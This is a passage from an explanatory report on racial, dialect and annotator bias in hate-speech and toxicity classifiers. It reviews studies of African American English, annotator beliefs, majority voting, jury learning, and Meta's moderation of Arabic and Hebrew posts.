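Sap and colleagues next ran both classifiers on tweets collected without regard to abuse. Across 56 million tweets, the Davidson classifier's average probability for "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The Founta classifier's average for "abusive" was 24.6% for AAE and 11.4% for white-aligned English. In a second dataset of 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, the average for "offensive" was 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors.

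Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) later audited Davidson's own dataset and four others in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier that gave every word or short phrase a weight. They then selected Twitter users whose language averaged at least 80% Black-aligned or white-aligned according to the same dialect estimator, and compared how often each classifier flagged the two groups' tweets.

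| Dataset | Annotators | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The dataset's authors | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | US crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | US crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | The dataset's authors | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
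| Founta | Crowd workers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Only one label was applied significantly more often to white-aligned tweets. The Waseem and Hovy classifier marked 0.3% of them as racist, compared with 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets. Most of its racist training examples were anti-Muslim, so it could learn little about anti-Black abuse.

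This simple classifier and Sap's neural network were both trained on the Davidson dataset, but on ordinary tweets the classifier flagged far fewer as offensive than the network's average probability would suggest. Although the two measures differ, the rate for AAE was more than double the rate for white-aligned English on both.

### Too many slurs in the sample

The Davidson dataset could have produced this disparity even with perfect labels. Some Hatebase terms are common in AAE, so searching for them collects many AAE tweets that contain slurs or swear words and few that don't. Others, such as "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", are usually harmless. If white-aligned tweets more often entered the dataset through words like these, annotators would have correctly labelled more of them as inoffensive. A model trained on the result would learn to treat AAE itself as a sign of offence, much as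 Jigsaw's early model learned to associate "gay" with toxicity.

The Founta dataset began with a random sample, and only 27% of its tweets are labelled "abusive", compared with 77% labelled "offensive" in Davidson's. The "abusive" label still correlates with AAE nearly as strongly. This suggests that the choice of tweets isn't the only cause of the correlation, but the comparison is imperfect because Founta's team also added tweets containing Hatebase terms.

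The correlation between Perspective's toxicity scores and AAE depends on which tweets are scored. Sap and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. When most tweets are harmless and few are in AAE, a classifier can flag tweets in one dialect twice as often as those in another and still show a low correlation, so the 0.06 doesn't mean that the disparity nearly vanishes in ordinary use.

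### Annotators who don't know the dialect

Annotators may also have misread AAE. Davidson and colleagues told workers to judge each tweet as a whole and not by any single offensive word, but that helps only if workers understand the rest of the tweet. Forty-eight percent of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody checked whether this affected the labels. The disparity also appears in the Waseem dataset, which was labelled by activists who knew about racism and sexism but may not have known the dialect. Annotators' beliefs matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites evidence that people with more racist views rate AAE as more toxic.

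Sap and colleagues tested the labelling explanation on 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets. Five workers in each of three groups rated whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, with "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The first group saw only the tweet, the second saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race.

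For AAE tweets, the mean rating for "offensive to anyone" was 0.55 when workers saw neither the tweet's dialect nor its author's likely race, and 0.44 when they saw either one. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with dialect information and to 30.1% with race information. When workers judged whether a tweet offended them personally, the mean rating fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with race information. The change with dialect information was not statistically significant.

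The same text thus received different labels depending on what the annotator knew about its author. But besides naming the dialect, the added instructions explained that certain words, including the n-word spelled with a final "a", are considered harmless in AAE. The examples in the race version included a tweet containing that word, marked as not toxic. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, and others may simply have followed the instructions. Sap and colleagues add that workers might have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about 75% of them were white.

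The published results cover only AAE tweets, so they do not show whether the extra instructions made workers more lenient in general. Unlike the experiment with added Wikipedia passages, this one did not include training a new classifier. It shows that instructions can change the labels for AAE tweets, but not how much training on those labels would reduce the classifiers' false positive rates of 46.3% and 26.0%.

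### Whether one dialect contains more offensive tweets

When Sap and colleagues compared flagging rates on ordinary tweets, they assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another. They state this assumption and say that testing it would require a deep understanding of how different communities use profanity. If a platform counts all swearing as offensive, and AAE tweets contain more of it, then an accurate classifier would flag AAE tweets more often.

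Davidson and colleagues checked part of this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The n-word with a final "a" appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, the Davidson classifier marked 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech and 41.8% as offensive. For white-aligned tweets, the figures were 64.5% and 34.7%. The classifier therefore flagged over 99% of the tweets in each group, and was slightly more likely to label the white-aligned ones as hate speech.

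For tweets containing "bitch", the results depended on the training data. The Davidson classifier flagged nearly all of them in both groups, while the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech.

The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. By a rough estimate, the n-word and "bitch" together explain at most a quarter of that gap. The classifier flagged almost every tweet that contained either word, so the n-word's higher frequency in Black-aligned tweets accounts for about 2.1 points. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones, which accounts for about 1.2 more. The researchers did not test other swear words, which could explain more of the gap.

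So the doubled flagging rate does not by itself measure error. This objection applies less to the false positive rates, which count only tweets that annotators had labelled differently from the model. But those rates depend on the annotators' labels being right. If annotators misread harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the measured rate for AAE would be too low.

### The dialect estimator as a proxy for race

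The estimator relies on words, and some of the words it associates with AAE also lead annotators to label a tweet offensive. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may contribute to their results. In the extreme case, the estimator would partly be detecting swearing, and the method itself would produce a correlation between AAE and offensiveness.

Sap and colleagues checked whether the correlations depended on particular words by removing all tweets with a given word, one word at a time, and recalculating. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was the weak correlation with "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word and its plural, both spelled with an "a". The correlation with "abusive" rose slightly. The test rules out dependence on any single word but not on swear words as a group, because the others remain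 each time.

The survey data provide a better test because they include authors' stated race, so the comparison needs no dialect estimator. Black authors' tweets still had an average probability of "offensive" about 1.5 times that of white authors' tweets, compared with a ratio of 2.1 by estimated dialect. The smaller gap could mean that the estimator exaggerates the disparity, or that many Black Americans don't tweet in AAE. The correlation between a tweet's estimated dialect and its author's stated race was only 0.21.

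A disparity by dialect differs from a disparity by race. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, notes that "racial bias" means different things in different studies of AAE. A classifier that penalises AAE also affects non-Black people who write in it, and may treat a Black author who writes in mainstream English the same as anyone else.

Grammar might be a better way to identify AAE. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (2025) tests whether models can identify two features, the habitual "be" ("he be working out") and multiple negation. Language models did better than the baseline, but unrelated features of the text also affected their answers. An estimator based on grammar would remove much of the overlap with swearing, though the tested models are not yet a reliable replacement.

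### Swear words or grammar

Builders could add harmless examples of swear words to the training data if those words cause most of the false flags, but this won't be enough if grammar causes them too. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of swear words and grammar. They trained a version of BERT on each of the Davidson and Founta datasets and ran both models on 50,000 tweets that the dialect estimator had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass".

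| Label | All 50,000 tweets | With swear words | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta: hate speech | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly affected the labels, especially the Founta model's hate label. But after the replacements, the Davidson model still labelled 64.1% of these tweets offensive, more than twice the rate for the whole collection. Some swear words remained, and in a check of 50 edited tweets, only 78% were free of swearing and had kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and broadly confirmed it, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements.

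Harris and colleagues identified AAE grammar by searching the tweets for typical words and phrases in four categories. The Davidson model labelled as offensive 28.3% of tweets with AAE auxiliary verbs, 27.9% of those with markers such as the habitual "be", and 28.7% of those with words such as "ain't". These rates are all close to the 28.5% for the whole collection. The fourth category, which included double negatives, matched only 138 tweets.

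This is weak evidence that grammar makes no difference, because the researchers compared AAE tweets that contained a listed feature with AAE tweets in general, which may well have had other features of AAE grammar. They recommend comparing directly with mainstream English next.

For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both dialects, keeping the content the same and changing the grammar and spelling. He asked 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each message was toxic. Eighteen answered "yes" more often for the AAE versions, and the average difference across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. The sample is small and the models are no longer the newest, but the result shows that changes in grammar and spelling alone can raise a toxicity rating.

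*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six earlier tools on tweets, YouTube text and two collections of spoken interviews. Most of the tools were also biased against African American English expressions, even after statistical controls for grammar, types of word and meaning.

Even if swearing explained the whole disparity, AAE speakers would still lose more harmless posts. Sabadin and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is only part of the problem, since AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data. In their view, training examples teach classifiers to recognise a message's form rather than its function. The HateCheck results on reclaimed slurs suggest that more examples of swearing in general would not correct this.

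### Open classifiers and machine-made labels

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found a similar disparity in toxic-bert, a freely available classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition rather than on those Twitter datasets. Across 10,000 tweets in each dialect, the average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for mainstream English. The median for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for most of the difference. Ghimire chose the tweets with the same dialect estimator and assumed that all of them were harmless, so the objections to the earlier comparisons also apply here.

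Language models now do some of the labelling that crowd workers used to do, but they can pass on the same bias. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers flagged AAE tweets more often than tweets in mainstream English and had a higher false positive rate for AAE.

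The researchers also tried adding dialect information to the prompt. When Sap and colleagues gave this information to people, they became less likely to label AAE tweets as offensive, but the models applied labels such as "hate" or "offensive" to these tweets more often. Naming the dialect may have triggered stereotypes that the models had absorbed in pretraining. A remedy that works with human annotators therefore can't be assumed to work in a prompt.

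Audits that use names or stated ethnicity may miss this kind of bias. In Törnberg's study, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with white names, but rated AAE speakers as less hireable. He suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found a similar contrast in hate speech detection, where signs of dialect changed language models' classifications more often than explicitly stating the speaker's ethnicity did, though larger models were more robust.

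### Reward models

Dialect bias can also enter a language model through a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers how to score new ones. Developers use these scores to train language models, including ones that later label or moderate posts. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE using grammar and spelling rules, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher.

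Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward model scored a refusal higher on the original prompt, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher on the AAE version.

All 17 models also gave higher scores on average to the mainstream answers than to their AAE translations. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models gave significantly higher scores to the AAE versions, six gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream ones, and two showed no significant difference. The machine translations may have sounded odd, since AAE-speaking linguistics students in an earlier test of the spelling rules had rated the output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written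 texts are also an imperfect test, because they were mostly tweets without prompts and reward models normally score answers to a question.

The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem than the lower scores for AAE answers, because both answers in each pair had gone through the same translation. This evidence still assumes that translation did not change which answer was better. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the data used to train reward models and suggest this as a partial explanation, but they did not test it by retraining a model with more AAE.

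## How the choice of annotators decides what is removed

When researchers told crowd workers that a tweet was in African American English, fewer of them called it offensive. Labels also change when different people follow the same instructions. A platform that hires annotators is therefore choosing, intentionally or not, whose idea of an offensive post its moderation model will learn.

### Annotators' beliefs

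Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two online studies in the United States. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing but no slurs. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including items from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

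The table gives the correlations from the study of 15 posts. A dash means that the researchers found no significant correlation.

| Annotator's trait | Rated anti-Black posts racist | Rated AAE posts racist | Rated swearing offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
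| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

The score for racist beliefs accounts for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English (AAE). Sap and colleagues present these results as one pattern, but the link for AAE posts is very weak. In the study of 571 posts, however, conservatives rated AAE as more offensive and more racist, especially when a post contained the n-word spelled with a final "a".

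An annotator's race mattered less than these beliefs. Black annotators found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated AAE tweets. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore do less to correct the labels on AAE tweets than one would expect.

Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they call this analysis a pilot.

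In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators further to the right applied the hate speech label slightly more often. Whether conservative annotators label more or less hate speech than others seems to depend on whom the posts attack.

### Raters from the group under discussion

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people judge comments about their own group differently. They recruited three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites, 382,500 in total. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and the rest mentioned neither.

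On average, the annotator pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and its difference from the African American pool could have been due to chance.

The pools differed much more on individual comments. On just over 12% of them, the African American pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. These differences went about equally in both directions, so they cancelled out in the overall averages. Some must be due to chance, because two panels of five raters from the same pool would also disagree at times. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those without. Either the raters' identities mattered or comments about identity are harder to judge.

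Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters objected to a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, but no control rater found it toxic. A model trained only on the control pool's labels would learn to flag the sympathetic comment and leave up the hostile one.

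Members of a targeted group may want less removed than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from annotators inside and outside the groups that posts were about. Outsiders gave higher ratings than insiders to posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

Goyal and colleagues then trained the same language model on each pool's labels for the same comments, so any difference between the models should come from the annotators. A higher AUC means a model is better at separating toxic from harmless text.

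| Labels used in training | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on news-site comments |
|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| African American pool | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored highest on HateCheck, the set of hate speech test cases, and lowest on ordinary comments. General crowd workers had labelled those comments, so a model that had learned LGBTQ raters' standards would be marked wrong where those raters disagreed with the crowd. A higher score on such a test can mean closer agreement with the usual annotators rather than better judgement.

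The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels was also less likely to score harmless comments containing "queer" or "homosexual" above real abuse. The model trained on the African American pool's labels did worse than the control on "gay" and "queer", so raters from one minority group can't be assumed to substitute for raters from another.

### Individuals differ more than groups

The largest set of individual ratings comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and had five of them rate each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. All five gave the same rating for only 15% of the comments. Ordinary posts would divide people less, because the researchers chose more comments from the range of Perspective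 scores where a pilot study had found the most disagreement.

They then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant:

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
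| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

If people who are not LGBTQ+ flagged 25% of comments, odds 1.64 times as high would mean that otherwise similar LGBTQ+ people flagged about 35%. Very religious people and LGBTQ+ people both flagged more than average, so the people who want posts flagged are not all on one political side.

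Men and women did not differ significantly in how often they flagged comments, but *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that gender and ethnicity were consistent sources of polarised labels. Both findings can be true because two groups can disagree about particular comments and still flag the same number overall, as Goyal's pools did.

A platform can infer little about what someone wants to see from that person's demographic group. Kumar and colleagues looked for the threshold on Perspective's score that best matched people's choices about which comments they would hide. A single threshold for everyone was right 37% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss because the researchers had optimised a different measure. Accuracy was 44% with a separate threshold for each age group, 36% with one for each race, and 68% with one for each person. The 68% is probably too high, since each person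 rated only 20 comments and the researchers seem to have set and tested the personal threshold on those same ratings.

### How a majority vote removes a minority's judgement

Most datasets discard disagreement among annotators before training starts. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found 48 that kept only the majority's label and nine that threw out the posts annotators disagreed on. More than half of the datasets gave no information about their annotators, so nobody can check whose views the majority vote removed.

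Suppose that a fifth of annotators always flag a certain post and the rest never do. A platform draws five annotators at random and goes with the majority, so it flags the post only if at least three of them come from that fifth:

$$P(\text{flag}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

A fifth of annotators object to the post, but a panel of five flags it only about 5.8% of the time. Adding annotators to the panel, the usual way to make labels more reliable, lowers the rate further, to about 1.2% for a panel of 11. If the platform instead doubled the minority's share of the pool to 40%, a panel of five would flag the post 32% of the time, still less than the group's share.

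The same arithmetic can lead the panel to flag harmless posts. If four fifths of annotators misread a joke in AAE as abuse, the panel flags the joke 94% of the time.

Builders can avoid the vote by training on the share of annotators who flagged each post. The model would then learn a score of 0.2 for the post in the example. But a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would leave up every such post, so the minority's judgement would still not affect what the platform removed.

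Majority labels also make models look better than they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.95 against the majority's labels. The AUC fell to 0.73 when the researchers also counted the other annotators' labels.

### Simulated pools of moderators

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used Kumar's ratings to estimate who benefits when the mix of moderators changes, keeping 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments by 16,221 respondents. Respondents had rated how toxic each comment was and said whether it should be allowed, should be removed or depended on the context. Women asked for removal more often than men did for the same comments, although women rated them slightly less toxic. Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents asked for removal more often than white ones, and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB)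 respondents more often than others.

In each run of their simulation, Chen and Lee drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix and took the comments that at least one of them had rated. For each comment, they randomly picked one team member who had rated it and used that person's recorded answer to decide whether the comment stayed. They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix. The simulation does not measure any platform, and the respondents gave their own opinions rather than applying a platform's rules.

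The outcome is the percentage fall in toxicity as a given group $g$ perceives it:

$$\text{reduction}_g = \frac{\text{average toxicity before}_g - \text{average toxicity after}_g}{\text{average toxicity before}_g}$$

As the share of men in the annotator pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. LGB users did worse than other users until LGB people made up about 40% of the pool. In the survey that Chen and Lee used, LGB people made up about 6% of the US population.

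Chen and Lee also built annotator pools to match real populations. With a pool that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a pool that matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators, about three quarters of whom are men, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in every pool, including the representative one, at between 10.6% and 13.5%. For LGB users, the reduction was between 9.3% and 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. When they repeated the simulation with other decision rules, such as a majority of five, Black and LGB users still had the smallest reductions.

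Part of that gap may arise because the formula measures reductions in percentages. Black and LGB respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic than others did, on a scale from 0 to 4 where the average rating was 0.99. If moderation lowered every group's average by 0.15 points, a group starting at 1.3 would see a reduction of only 11.5%, compared with 15% for a group starting at 1.0, and would therefore appear less protected.

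The simulation also probably exaggerates how much people benefit from moderators of their own group. Only 12% of the comments had a rating from at least one Hispanic respondent, and under 1% had two, so when a Hispanic moderator removed a comment, the "Hispanic" toxicity rating for it was nearly always that same person's. In the main simulation, the reduction for Hispanic users fell by 11 to 12 points when Chen and Lee replaced the representative pool with the Reddit pool or one matching people with moderation experience. When they used a model to fill in the decisions that respondents had not made, it fell by only 3 to 4 points. The result for women is much more robust. Switching to the Reddit pool lowered their reduction by 5.4 points in the main simulation and 4.5 with the filled-in decisions, and most comments had ratings from several women.

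Finally, the formula measures only the benefits of removal, not whose posts are removed. A pool that deleted many harmless posts in AAE could therefore still score well for Black users if those users rated the remaining posts as less toxic.

### Modelling each annotator

If the majority label discards information, dataset builders can start by publishing every annotator's label. Goyal's and Kumar's teams both did so, which let other researchers recount the votes in new ways. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, lists other datasets that do this and also describe their annotators. Those descriptions can put privacy at risk, because an attacker might identify an annotator from details such as sexual orientation, race and age.

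A model trained on individual labels can learn to predict how each annotator would rate a new post. Gordon and colleagues built such a model from Kumar's ratings. It combines numerical representations of the comment, the annotator and each group the annotator belongs to. On Kumar's scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, and the new model's by 0.61. For Black annotators the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, and for white annotators from 0.87 to 0.60. A version that used annotators' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

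Jury learning uses these predictions to make decisions. An operator specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four racial groups. The system picks annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the results. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median, so that one unusual jury doesn't decide the outcome. The operator can use different juries for different topics, and can ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

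Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries instead of a standard classifier changed 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that had already divided the annotators. The researchers changed the type of model and the choice of jurors at the same time, so some of these changes may come from the model. The figure also doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed answer to check them against.

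Chen and Lee recommend jury learning as a remedy, but someone still has to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues concede that an operator could leave out a group that matters, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist model. They also worry that platforms could blame the jury for unpopular decisions, and they want operators to publish who sits on it. People could then argue about the choice, but the operator would still have to decide how many seats to give to very religious people and to LGBTQ+ people, two groups that flag more than average but may well want different posts removed.

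Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from one dataset, Kumar's ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) and *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also tested their methods partly on it. The comments date from 2019 and 2020, and the raters were all US crowd workers. If those workers rated carelessly or unusually, the error would affect all of this research.

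### One written standard

The alternative is to write a detailed rule and train annotators to apply it, whatever they personally think. Platforms have good reasons to prefer this, since they already have policies and users can reasonably expect the same policy to apply to everyone.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much a detailed rule helps. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset.

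| What annotators received | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 0.78 |

Giving annotators a short definition was no better than asking for their opinions. Many projects give crowd workers little more than that, then treat their labels as if the workers had followed a common rule. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so much of the variation between annotators may come from vague instructions.

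A written rule also makes mistakes easier to find. When annotators are supposed to apply one rule, a disagreement means somebody misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and the builders can fix either. Users can also read the rule and object to a particular sentence in it, which is much easier than arguing with the average of 12 simulated jurors.

High agreement doesn't mean that the labels are right, since twenty annotators who all misunderstand a dialect in the same way will agree perfectly. Expertise in the subject is not enough either. A classifier trained on tweets labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists still flagged AAE more often. Röttger and colleagues warn that the labelling rule may ignore minority views if the people affected have no part in writing it. Those people may not agree among themselves, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out about reclaimed slurs.

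None of these studies tested whether annotators with detailed guidelines still disagree along racial or political lines. Sap's and Kumar's teams asked annotators for their personal opinions, and Röttger and colleagues reported agreement for each group as a whole. Goyal's raters had a short definition and passed a screening test, and their pools differed little on average but still disagreed about particular comments. A platform could run this test cheaply by giving its own guidelines to several pools of trained annotators and looking at the posts where the pools disagree. It could then rewrite the rule for those posts, or decide openly which group's reading to follow.

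## Arabic, Hebrew and other languages with uneven training data

Annotators may misunderstand posts in their own language when the dialect is unfamiliar. Arabic has about 30 dialects, and a reviewer in Morocco can easily misread a post from Gaza.

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, civil society organisations wrote to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, later asked for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the study from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

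BSR's staff had more access than outside auditors usually get. They interviewed Meta employees and people affected by the moderation, reviewed individual removals and analysed internal data on human and automated decisions. But they published no error rates, because the data did not meet their standard for detailed disclosure, and they warned readers not to treat the findings as an audit.

### Moderation in the two languages in May 2021

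Meta had a "hostile speech" classifier for Arabic, a moderation model for detecting hate speech and calls for violence without user reports. It had no working equivalent for Hebrew. BSR also found over-enforcement (wrongful removals and account penalties) and under-enforcement (rule-breaking posts left up) in both languages, though not equally.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile speech classifier | Yes | None that worked |
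| Human reviewers | Too few, and some may not have known the dialect | Too few, after departures in the preceding weeks, but fluent |
| Over-enforcement | Greater per user | Some individual cases |
| Under-enforcement | Some, including incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas | Greater, according to staff and internal material |

Meta's systems flagged potentially rule-breaking Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's lack of a Hebrew classifier and to its rules on terrorist organisations. Human reviewers could not compensate because the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days.

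The finding on over-enforcement accounts for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in the region, but not for how much they posted. If Palestinians posted twice as much per person as Hebrew speakers during the fighting, a classifier with the same false positive rate in both languages would wrongly remove twice as many posts per Palestinian user. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. The evidence on under-enforcement is even weaker, because Meta had no measure of it and BSR relied on interviews and internal documents.

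A wrongful removal could also affect a user's later posts. Meta recorded a strike against the account, and strikes could make the account harder to find in search or push its posts lower in other people's feeds. If the user did not appeal, the strike stayed.

Some of the errors came from human mistakes or technical faults rather than machine learning. A worker in Meta's outsourced operations added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to post about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. On 5 and 6 May, a technical fault stopped Instagram users around the world from re-sharing posts in their stories. A Palestinian user whose posts disappeared or lost their audience could not have known whether the cause was one of these errors or a biased classifier.

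### Intended and unintended bias

The Oversight Board had not defined "bias", so BSR distinguished intentional bias, where a company deliberately treats some people differently, from unintentional bias, where a policy that looks neutral, or that the law requires, affects some people differently. BSR found no evidence that Meta or individual employees had set out to harm or favour a group, but found several instances of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

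Much of that bias came from the rules. Meta banned praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which draws on US terrorist designations, and BSR observed that such designations around the world focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas was on the list and also governed Gaza. The ban had no exception for praising a listed group's actions as a government, so Palestinians could break it by making the kind of political comment that Israelis could freely make about their own government. The penalties were also unusually severe. A classifier that applied this policy perfectly would still have removed more Palestinian than Israeli political speech, and changing its training data would not have helped.

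According to internal documents described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, the policy on boycotts required moderators to remove calls to boycott Jewish or Muslim shops but allowed them to leave up calls to boycott Arab shops.

BSR also thought the moderation system was probably less precise in Arabic than in Hebrew, regardless of the rules. Hebrew is more standardised, and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers were likely to understand both the words and the situation. Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. The classifiers were "likely less accurate" for Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common and the training labels came from reviewers who may have misread it.

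### How uneven data leads to both kinds of error

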